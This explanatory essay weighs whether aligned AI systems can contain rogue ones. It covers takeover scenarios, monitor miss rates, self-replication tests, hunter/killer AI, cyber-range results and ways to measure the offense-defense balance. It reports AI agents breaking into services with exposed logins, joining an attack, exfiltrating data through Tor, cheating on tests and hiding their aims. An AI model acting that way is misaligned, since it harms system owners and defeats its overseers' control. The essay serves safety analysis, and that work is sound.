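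## Using aligned AI systems to contain rogue or misused ones

When a dangerous AI runs on stolen machines or a criminal's own computer, its developer can't switch it off. One proposal is to have trustworthy AI systems, which would outnumber the dangerous ones and have far more computing power, find and stop them. The defending systems would have to be aligned, meaning that they reliably try to do what the people responsible for them want.

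According to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, supporters of the idea include Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who led Meta's AI research for years. Proposals vary greatly in ambition. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants specialized models that learn what normal activity looks like in a single setting, such as a power grid or a DNA printer, and step in when something deviates. Banks already use models of this kind to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. At the other extreme, the newsletter essay *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* calls for "Hunter AIs" to patrol the internet and neutralize swarms of rogue agents.

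### Why defenders might win

The main argument for this approach is that the defenders are likely to have more resources. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND think tank study, points out that a rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from one device after another, while its opponents could use whole data centers.

Defenders can also work openly. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025), an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, notes that defenders can have legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities. A defender can phone the owner of an infected server without having to trick him, as a rogue agent would. Defenders can also share what they learn, so once one bank has described an intruder, every other bank can look for it the same morning. And they may not need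 to be cleverer than the attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that attack and defense depend on the same knowledge, since both sides have to understand how a system works and search it for weaknesses.

Defenders who outnumber a rogue AI overall can still be outnumbered on the networks it attacks. Suppose a rogue AI runs 1,000 copies of itself and the defenders run 100,000, but the defenders have ten million networks to protect. Each network then gets, on average, one hundredth of a defender's attention, while the rogue AI can send 100 copies to each of ten networks.

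Patching in advance removes much of this disadvantage, because one fix protects every network that installs it and nobody has to stand guard afterward. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, therefore proposes using AI to improve the world's cybersecurity beforehand, so that a rogue system would find it harder to copy itself off its developer's servers or break into other machines to run on. Project Glasswing had a similar purpose, and Carlsmith's plan would face the same problem of owners who don't install fixes. It would also need chips that are already in use, and a company that set aside a tenth of its chips to repair other people's software would earn less than a rival that rented out all of its own.

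### Two kinds of takeover

Barten and Martin consider two ways an AI might try to seize power. In the gradual one, companies and governments come to depend on a system that hides its aims. It gains control of factories or robots and then strikes once, perhaps with tailored biological weapons, while disabling military command. In the sudden one, an AI that hacks better than people but doesn't understand strategy deeply escapes from a laboratory and attacks immediately. It might shut down power and banking, blackmail people, or try to get someone to make a known pathogen.

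Barten and Martin think a misaligned AI might attack before it was sure of winning, although it is often said that it would wait. It might expect its developer to replace it within months, in which case a small chance of success would be better than none. It might want something much less than world power, or it might overestimate itself. Defenders of similar ability would have their best chance against an early, clumsy attack, and survivors would take the danger more seriously afterward.

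Barten and Martin sort the defenses into three groups:

- **Protection of particular targets**, such as software, DNA suppliers, the power grid and public information. They include the idea of having aligned systems do the profitable work in an economy, so that a rogue one can't easily earn money.
- **AI safety and policy**, which covers tests for hidden aims before release, monitoring afterward, and international rules.
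- **Decision support**, meaning forecasting and crisis tools that help officials understand an attack and agree on a response.

An invented example illustrates the groups. A logistics system called LogiCore-7 passes every test before release, then secretly plants copies of itself in connected systems and breaks into the controls of its partners' warehouses. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power. People use forecasting tools to help decide what to disconnect, and they isolate the system in time.

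The story ends well because its authors let the monitors notice. A real test was less encouraging. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks by AI. It caught eight of them every time and never caught 20. These counts imply that an average run caught at least 23 percent of the attacks. If the runs had failed independently, ten of them would have missed only

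0.77¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent of the attacks, but they missed half. Running the same monitor again added little, because it kept missing the same attacks. LogiCore-7's opponents did better by watching different signals with different tools.

### Obeying the law and losing in one place

Barten and Martin think defenders have a basic disadvantage because an aligned AI must obey the law, like the people and companies it answers to. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can break into and hire people with money from hacked accounts. This also weakens the idea of crowding rogue systems out of the economy, since law-abiding systems can't compete with them at theft.

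The other handicap is what they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one field, such as hacking or biology, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defenses in other fields are useless. This is true almost by definition, but it is uncertain whether any one field is enough. An AI that defeated all computer security could shut down banks and power stations, but it would still need people or robots to do things for it. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to find them.

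The theorem does show where effort is most useful. Suppose that winning in any of five fields is enough, and that in each field defenders have three independent layers of defense, each of which misses one attempt in five. An attempt gets past all three with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the attacker tries once in each field, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.992⁵ ≈ 0.04

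If one of the five fields has a single layer instead of three, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8 × 0.992⁴ ≈ 0.23

so the weakest field accounts for most of the danger. Barten and Martin guess that biology currently favors attackers strongly and hacking moderately. They call these ratings speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, which means that people could face an existential threat even after researchers had learned to align AI.

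### Cheap superweapons

Some people think decentralized defense is hopeless because advanced AI will eventually make some weapon both cheap and impossible to defend against. Suppose a million people could make a weapon, and one in a million of them tries each year, for an average of one attempt a year. Defenses that stop 99 percent of attempts would let one through every century, which might be tolerable for a weapon that destroys a building but not for one that ends civilization. If only 100 people could make it, and each was as likely to try, there would be one attempt every 10,000 years. On this view, some central authority has to get the most powerful AI first, remove the dangerous abilities from the versions other people use, and keep anyone else from building their own.

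Supporters add that defense becomes unaffordable as threats multiply, because an attacker can release two viruses at once for much less than it costs a government to prepare for several pandemics. This argument is good for vaccines but poor for filters and respirators, which would stop two airborne viruses as well as one.

The argument also requires such a weapon to exist and be cheap to make. Mirror bacteria are the best-known candidate, and governments could restrict research on them without controlling all of AI. A weapon that is cheap to design may also be expensive to build and test. These replies don't help if an AI designs a weapon nobody had thought of. But the possibility of an unknown weapon is a weak basis for a permanent monopoly on AI, because the same reasoning would justify a monopoly on almost any powerful technology.

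### Trust and permission

*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists two things the plan needs, the first of which is a reliable way to make the defending AI good. Nobody has one yet. The defender needs good values if its job is to break into strangers' computers and decide what to delete there, but not if it only watches one power grid and raises an alarm.

Having many defenders also helps little if they all share the same flaw. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test joined the attack. Defenders from several developers would be less likely to go wrong together, although Barten and Martin worry that different systems might still collude.

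People might also not trust a good AI enough to let it act. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives this as one reason why good artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems about as capable as people across the board) would often fail to stop bad ones. He thinks ordinary remedies such as better cybersecurity and international coordination are unlikely to be enough. The other options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that their makers cannot correct.

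Even a trusted defender needs permission. Barten and Martin compare five legal forms it could take.

| Form | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers over anyone else's |
| Police | Act against crimes in its own territory | Can't stop an AI that breaks no law or runs abroad |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Normally can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
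| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict |
| Sovereign | Do anything the constitution allows | The AI has taken over the work of government |

Containing a dangerous AI is much easier if its owner wants help, as OpenAI would have in July. But an owner may think the system is harmless, or want it to take over because he believes it would govern better than people do.

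*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. The agents had used exposed logins to get into at least four services. An aligned AI system sent after them into those services without the owners' consent would have been doing much the same thing, so it would need a legal exemption.

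Permission is harder to get when nobody knows whose AI is attacking. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

### How quickly a copy would have to be found

Speed matters most if an agent can copy itself from machine to machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could break into a server, install a working AI model there and run it. They work with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities.

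| Model | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight, runs on one chip) | 33% |

The figures leave out attempts the models refused to make. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

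The targets were easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defenses and a powerful enough chip, and the researchers told the model where to find the server. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the real internet would be the main obstacle. The larger Qwen model's success rate also fell as the chain grew, from 19 percent on the first server to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

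The researchers also told the models to replicate themselves. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that models' success rate at self-replication in its tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, though no model tried it spontaneously. By contrast, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate themselves under pressure. This is weak evidence that they were trying to escape, because the agents had ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load on a group of servers, and starting another copy is a sensible way to handle a heavy load.

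The rates allow a rough estimate of how fast defenders would have to be. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds with probability p, and survives for T hours before somebody removes it. It then makes p × T new copies on average. As in an epidemic, the outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1, so defenders have to remove each copy within 1/p hours. If owners have already patched nine in ten of the possible targets, p falls to a tenth and defenders have ten times as long.

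| Chance that an hour's attempt succeeds | Time to remove each copy, no targets patched | Time to remove each copy, nine in ten patched |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 33% | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| 81% | 74 minutes | 12 hours |

Hugging Face locked out its intruders after about 45 hours. That was quick by ordinary standards, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to notice a break-in. People working at Hugging Face's pace would have enough time only if machines were patched and the attacker was poor. The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that a copy wastes an hour on every patched machine. However, an outbreak would slow as it ran out of machines with suitable chips, which would help the defenders.

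Human responders therefore can't contain attackers alone if the attackers become good at copying themselves. Axios reports that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would let software act before anyone has read the alert. That is practical on OpenAI's own computers, where a false alarm means some lost work, but a false alarm on a hospital's network could be dangerous.

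### If the rogue AI has already spread

Vermeer's RAND study is about the case in which all this fails. He considered three ways the United States might respond quickly and alone to a rogue AI that was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe.

The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would deliver a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about

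15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

A windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, so the data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike.

A government could try to contain a rogue AI by shutting down the internet. Thirteen root servers support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. If all of them went down, most lookups would fail after about a day. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would require action at hundreds of sites in many countries, and traffic would still flow through other routes. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would have to find and stop it without the internet.

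The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would hack into one machine after another, rewriting themselves to suit each, and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would remove the rogue AI from infected machines. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. He suspects that no hunter/killer could both defeat the rogue AI and stay under human control, because the restrictions that keep it obedient may make it lose, though the hunter/killer's larger supply of computing power might make up for that. He would like the vermin to have an off switch but treats it as optional, since the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

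He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and make plans with other countries before a crisis. This weighs against plans to build hunters after an escape, but he did not study defenders that patch systems beforehand. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing now in limiting what an AI could attack.

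### How far ahead defenders have to be

The friendly-AI plan's second requirement is a lasting strategic advantage over any dangerous system. If that advantage has to come from better models, somebody must keep the best ones away from attackers. This is nonproliferation, and it would have to last as long as the threat did. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, so the lead is short and defenders must regain it with every new model. They may also lose part of it to the "alignment tax", the loss of ability or speed that comes from making a system safe.

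If defenders need only rough parity with attackers, as the symmetry thesis suggests, publishing a model gives attackers nothing that defenders lack. Diffusion would then be safe in this respect, provided defenders used the models as quickly as attackers did. Hugging Face locked out very capable agents with ordinary measures, which is mild evidence that parity, or even less, is enough. But those agents were not trying very hard to stay.

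Neither plan works if the attacker is a superintelligence with no equal. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, the outcome depends on whether the AI faces only humans or other capable AIs as well. MIRI thinks one superintelligence would be enough to destroy humanity, partly because nobody could trust other superintelligences. Seth Herd, replying to Barten and Martin, thought their defenses might work against AI of roughly human ability and give people months or years of extra safety, but would fail against anything far more capable. In the long run he expected only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover to succeed.

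Defenders could also have the same models as attackers but better hardware. Governments would then let model weights spread but track large groups of chips, so that a rogue AI could not run many copies of itself for long. This approach is weaker than the control Hendrycks and colleagues want. It works well against models that need a data center but badly against Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

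A third possibility is to make the targets so hard to attack that defenders don't need a lead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply to MIRI in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation and physics. It can't guess a long random password by being clever. It could persuade someone to reveal the password, but a system can require several people to act together. If an AI could persuade any one guard a third of the time, five independent guards would all give in once in 243 attempts on average.

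In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, Barten likes that hardening would protect people from everyone's AI, including open-weight models. He is much less confident in the methods, because human attackers have already beaten several of them. Stuxnet, for example, reached machines with no internet connection. He also doubts that governments would harden nuclear plants, food supplies and cars in time.

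A government that can't tell which of these views is right could follow *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It recommends that the United States put resilience first, instead of racing to build advanced AI or restricting it, so that the country could avoid disaster however AI develops.

### When the defender is the danger

The owner of a system strong enough to stop every rogue AI could also use it against political opponents. The hunter AIs in *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* would patrol the whole internet, and a system that can enter any computer to look for a rogue AI can also read everything else on it. The essay calls for a direct line between Washington and Beijing to manage the risk. That might prevent a war over a mistaken attack, but it wouldn't protect journalists in either country from their own government.

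Barten and Martin suggest that the more powerful a defender is, the more the public would object to its acting outside the law. They can imagine a backlash so strong that the defender would have to take over the world to be allowed to act even slightly illegally.

Some people who accept the argument about cheap superweapons also accept a monopoly, perhaps shared by the American and Chinese governments. They expect AI to create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could give everybody a comfortable life with a small share of it. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. They also think less generous rulers could not push the generous ones aside, because each group would have weapons terrible enough to deter an attack.

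This guarantee is weak because everyone else would depend on the goodwill of rulers they could not remove. The arrangement also relies on superweapons to keep the peace among the rulers. That is safer with two owners than with a million, but it still has to work every time. And people may want a say in how the world runs as well as a comfortable life.

A narrower mandate reduces the danger. Defenders could operate only on computers whose owners had invited them, or pursue one identified rogue AI under a temporary court order. Each limit leaves places where a rogue AI could hide, so a government that expected a superintelligence would consider the limits reckless, but they look reasonable for the agents of 2026. A company that rents out chips needs no new powers to cut off a customer whose software is attacking other people.

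## What measurements could settle the dispute

Whether defenders need a lead over attackers or can manage with rough parity is a factual question, but for hacking there is no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or for tracking how quickly they improve, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). The National Academies, private nonprofits that advise the United States on science, published the paper in June as a "rapid expert consultation", which offers analysis but no formal findings or recommendations.

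The experts consulted nevertheless expect attackers to gain first, because AI easily speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving employees. It speeds up defenders' work less, since they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything. The advantage may later pass to defenders because they can see inside their own networks. AI that continuously inspects and repairs those networks could give them a lead that attackers would struggle to copy. Limits on access may gain time, but the experts doubt the limits can last.

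Supporters of restriction can stress the early period in this forecast, and supporters of diffusion can stress the later one. Paul England, a co-author whom Galvin (2026) quotes in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, says the main task is to shorten the interval between the two. Checking whether that interval is getting shorter would require an agreed measure.

No single number would be enough to settle the dispute. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how AI might change each. He concludes that defining one overall balance is probably not feasible, or even desirable, because people use the term for spending, damage, a state's power to coerce its rivals, or the nuisance of remembering many passwords. If a bank doubles its security budget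 and its losses to thieves fall by half, the balance has shifted toward attackers when measured by spending but toward defenders when measured by damage. Spending is also hard to measure, since published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of up to a million.

### Tests with nobody defending

Most tests of hacking ability measure only the attacker. Britain's AISI runs such tests on simulated company networks called "ranges". When Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one in April 2026, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy.

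Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes separate systems for the office, administration and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The model starts without a login and has to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research systems. The builders planted a route to the goal in earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI spent five months on the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

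On December 1, AISI announced that two had.

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78 percent, twelve straight successes would happen less than one time in twenty, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. The result is weaker evidence about other networks. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The testers had also turned off the models' own safeguards and a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.

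Other differences make the result look too low. AISI says that better tools, a bigger budget or human steering could improve on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, which covers advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones.

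The test's largest omission is that nobody was responding to the intruder. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI was watching, so the NCSC says the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a security team has a fixed chance of noticing and expelling the intruder each hour, and the model needs its median time to finish.

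| Chance of expulsion per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes | GPT-6 Astra finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% |

Without defenders, the two models look equally dangerous and differ only in price. Against even mediocre defenders, the faster model is several times as likely to succeed. The hourly chances are invented, and a real intruder could work more slowly to make less noise or start again after being expelled. But AISI's results are consistent with every row, and a water company would want to know which row describes its own defenses.

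Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, the attacker can use. On earlier ranges, AISI found that a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A comparison between attack and defense therefore means little unless both sides have similar token budgets. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a score can also include successes that the model got by exploiting the test.

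The same ability can help defenders. AISI asked models to examine its own research platform, and one found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, about as much as a median GPT-6.2 Astra break-in. Neither figure includes the labor of making repairs.

### A contest that rewarded repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, came closer to a paired measure because it scored both finding flaws and repairing them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked on open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A working patch earned three to six points, while an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. Late entries earned less than early ones. The organizers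 tested each patch against the attack inputs from all seven teams, and the patch also had to leave the program working.

The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, given at the award ceremony, had counted 70 planted flaws, which gave rates of 77 and 61 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes the 77 percent to a single entrant, but that figure is the combined result of all seven teams.

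Both numbers matter in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument, in which better search by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The contest's systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, about 80 percent. If attackers had found the same 54, they would have had 11 left to exploit. This is encouraging for plans to spread AI, especially as the average patch took only 45 minutes.

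Nobody had to install the patches that AI tools produced in the Pentagon's contest. Jen Roberts, an official at the health research agency that helped fund the contest, said that patching software in health care takes 491 days on average (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*).

DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task in the contest, where a task is any proof, patch or correct judgment of a bug report that scored as a success. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single team would have spent less, since the seven duplicated much of one another's work, but $8,300 is closer than $152 to what the whole contest cost per repair.

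The contest had no attackers trying to get past the patches. DARPA had included them nine years earlier in the Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine tournament (DARPA, 2016). Zhang and colleagues explain that each machine wrote exploits against its opponents while patching its own software. That software was custom-made for the tournament, so the results were weak evidence about real software, but the format could work on a range like Zero Energy.

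### Seven measures and what each result would mean

A measurement can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that attackers or defenders would win once a strong hacking model is everywhere. She expects such a model to take over an unwatched network with probability 0.9 if attackers have the advantage and 0.8 if defenders do. After reading about Zero Energy, her probability that attackers have the advantage should be

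0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

so the result has barely moved her. Now suppose that attackers beat live defenders in a fair contest, which she had expected with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Her estimate should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks, which link many probabilities of this kind, to help decide how much cyber risk from AI is too much.

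The table below proposes seven measures that supporters of restriction and of diffusion should expect to come out differently.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Reading that favors restriction | Reading that favors diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws fixed before exploitation | Auditors follow a random sample of flaws, including unpublished ones, until owners install a fix or somebody attacks | Under half, or falling as models improve | Well over half, in small organizations as well as large ones |
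| Time to exploit against time to patch | Researchers record when a working exploit for each flaw appears and how many machines have the fix by then | Most machines are still exposed | Most machines already have the fix |
| Attack success against live defenders at equal budgets | Testers run repeated contests on a realistic range, with people and AI defending it | Attackers usually win, even when defenders spend more | Attackers usually lose, even when they spend more |
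| Novice laboratory success with current models | Researchers repeat the 2025 trial with newer models and more people | AI raises success substantially | A trial large enough to detect a modest gain finds none |
| Time from sequence to countermeasure | Health agencies hold surprise drills with a harmless virus | An outbreak would outrun the countermeasure | Protection reaches people while an outbreak is still small |
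| Time to detect and stop a rogue agent | Testers release harmless agents without warning the responders | Agents can copy themselves faster than responders remove them | Responders remove agents before they can make a copy |
| Realized losses | Governments collect incident reports and insurers' claims | Losses jump when strong models become freely available | Losses stay flat or fall |

Averages could make the two patching measures misleading. Suppose an exploit appears ten days after a fix, when 90 of 100 banks have installed the fix but only 20 of 100 clinics have. Overall, 55 percent of the organizations are protected, which looks like a narrow advantage for defenders, but 80 percent of the clinics are open to attack. The figures would need to be reported separately for each type of organization, and counts of fixed flaws would need to be compared with the total number of flaws. ITPro's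 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, but that count doesn't show what share of the flaws remains or whether intruders found any of them first.

Contests against live defenders would come closest to measuring the offense–defense balance. Testers could vary the budgets to find the ratio at which attackers win half the time. If defenders had to spend $500 to hold a $100 attack to even odds, the contest would be offense-dominant at 1:5. Deciding what to count as the defender's cost is harder. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year to watch its network, and each attempt to break in costs the intruder $168. At 100 attempts a year, the company spends $1,000 per attempt, about six times as much as the intruder. At 1,000 attempts, it spends $100 per attempt, less than the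 intruder does. The ratio depends on how often people attack, which a contest can't determine.

Parts of this measure already exist. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models at fixed cost levels on both hacking puzzles and investigations of past break-ins, but it doesn't pit the models against one another. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker tool lets infrastructure operators test AI in both roles and make a scenario harder until the model fails. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 percent when the company's automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company promotes such defenses, so somebody independent should repeat the test, but the wide range of results suggests that the details of the network matter a great deal.

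A new laboratory trial would have to be much larger than the one in 2025, in which about 5 or 6 percent of each group finished the core tasks. Suppose that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

people in each group. At the earlier trial's cost per participant, the study would cost roughly $11 million. If AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent, fewer than 50 people in each group would be enough. A small trial of current models could therefore reveal a dramatic change, but if it found nothing, a doubling would remain possible.

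The meaning of one measurement can also depend on another. A vaccine that arrives after 100 days is too late if infections double every week, but soon enough if filters and respirators keep the outbreak shrinking. Drills should therefore time the whole response, from the laboratory work until people have the protection in hand.

For rogue agents, timing should start at the first unauthorized act. AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. CyberScoop reports that on July 28 AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A drill with harmless agents would also make it possible to count the incidents that nobody noticed.

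Losses matter most to the public, but they are hard to interpret while restrictions are in force. If damage stays low while the strongest models are private, one side can say that restriction works and the other that the danger was exaggerated. Comparing losses before and after the release of a strong open-weight model would give better evidence, but somebody has to record the earlier losses. The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027, which leaves little time to start. Britain is considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained to ITPro that the plan has no timetable and might cover only the operators of essential services, not AI companies.

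Researchers should add defenders' spending to the losses. If hospitals pay twice as much for security to keep thefts at last year's level, attackers have imposed a cost even though the total stolen hasn't changed. All seven measures concern who wins after a capability spreads, not whether anyone can stop the spread. The best evidence on that second question is that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones.

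### What the measures would leave open

Some threats are too rare for researchers to detect a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two yearly rates for a large human-caused epidemic, 0.3 and 1.5 percent. The probability of ten years without one is 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates would be only 53 percent confident in the lower one after ten years without such an epidemic, a change as small as the one Zero Energy produced. Measuring everyday losses doesn't solve this problem, because a fall in card fraud is not evidence about whether someone will shut down a national power grid.

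Counts of software flaws are biased because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. If a company finds 100 flaws, fixes 60 and publishes those, an outsider sees 60 flaws, all fixed. Contests that plant flaws avoid this bias because the organizers know the total. The AI Cyber Challenge could therefore report that teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, but nobody knows how many more there were.

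Researchers could estimate the hidden total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose that one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, and that 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws, and the total is about

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

This works only if the teams search independently. If both use similar AI models and 45 flaws are on both lists, the estimate falls to about 67, even though the program still has 100. The teams would then think they had found nearly everything, while an attacker with a different model could find the rest. An auditor would have to use searchers who work in different ways, and even then couldn't be sure whether they shared a blind spot.

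Attackers also adapt to defenses. If banks hire AI defenders and criminals move to clinics, attack success at banks will fall while the number of victims stays the same. A measure that covers only the best-protected organizations would show this as progress. In 2026, outside researchers who had searched the Glasswing partners' code made a similar move to other companies' products. Tests also go out of date, and a contest that uses last year's attack methods will overstate how well this year's defenders perform. AISI plans to rebuild Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

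Results from current systems may not apply to a superintelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, and within months GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Someone who had tested only Sol would have called the network secure, and even AISI, which knew these models well, expected it to last longer. A defense that stops one generation of models every time can therefore fail every time against the next, though this doesn't show that a superintelligence would defeat every defense.

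Testers could check part of MIRI's claim by giving attackers the newest model and defenders one that was six months old, then a year old. They could measure how quickly the defense failed and whether giving defenders ten times as much computing power made up for the difference. If extra resources compensated for a large gap in ability, containing a rogue AI with many weaker systems would look more realistic. If defenders lost as soon as they fell slightly behind, that would support a halt. MIRI could still reply that two models a year apart differ far less than either does from a superintelligence, and nobody could test whether the results would carry over without building one.
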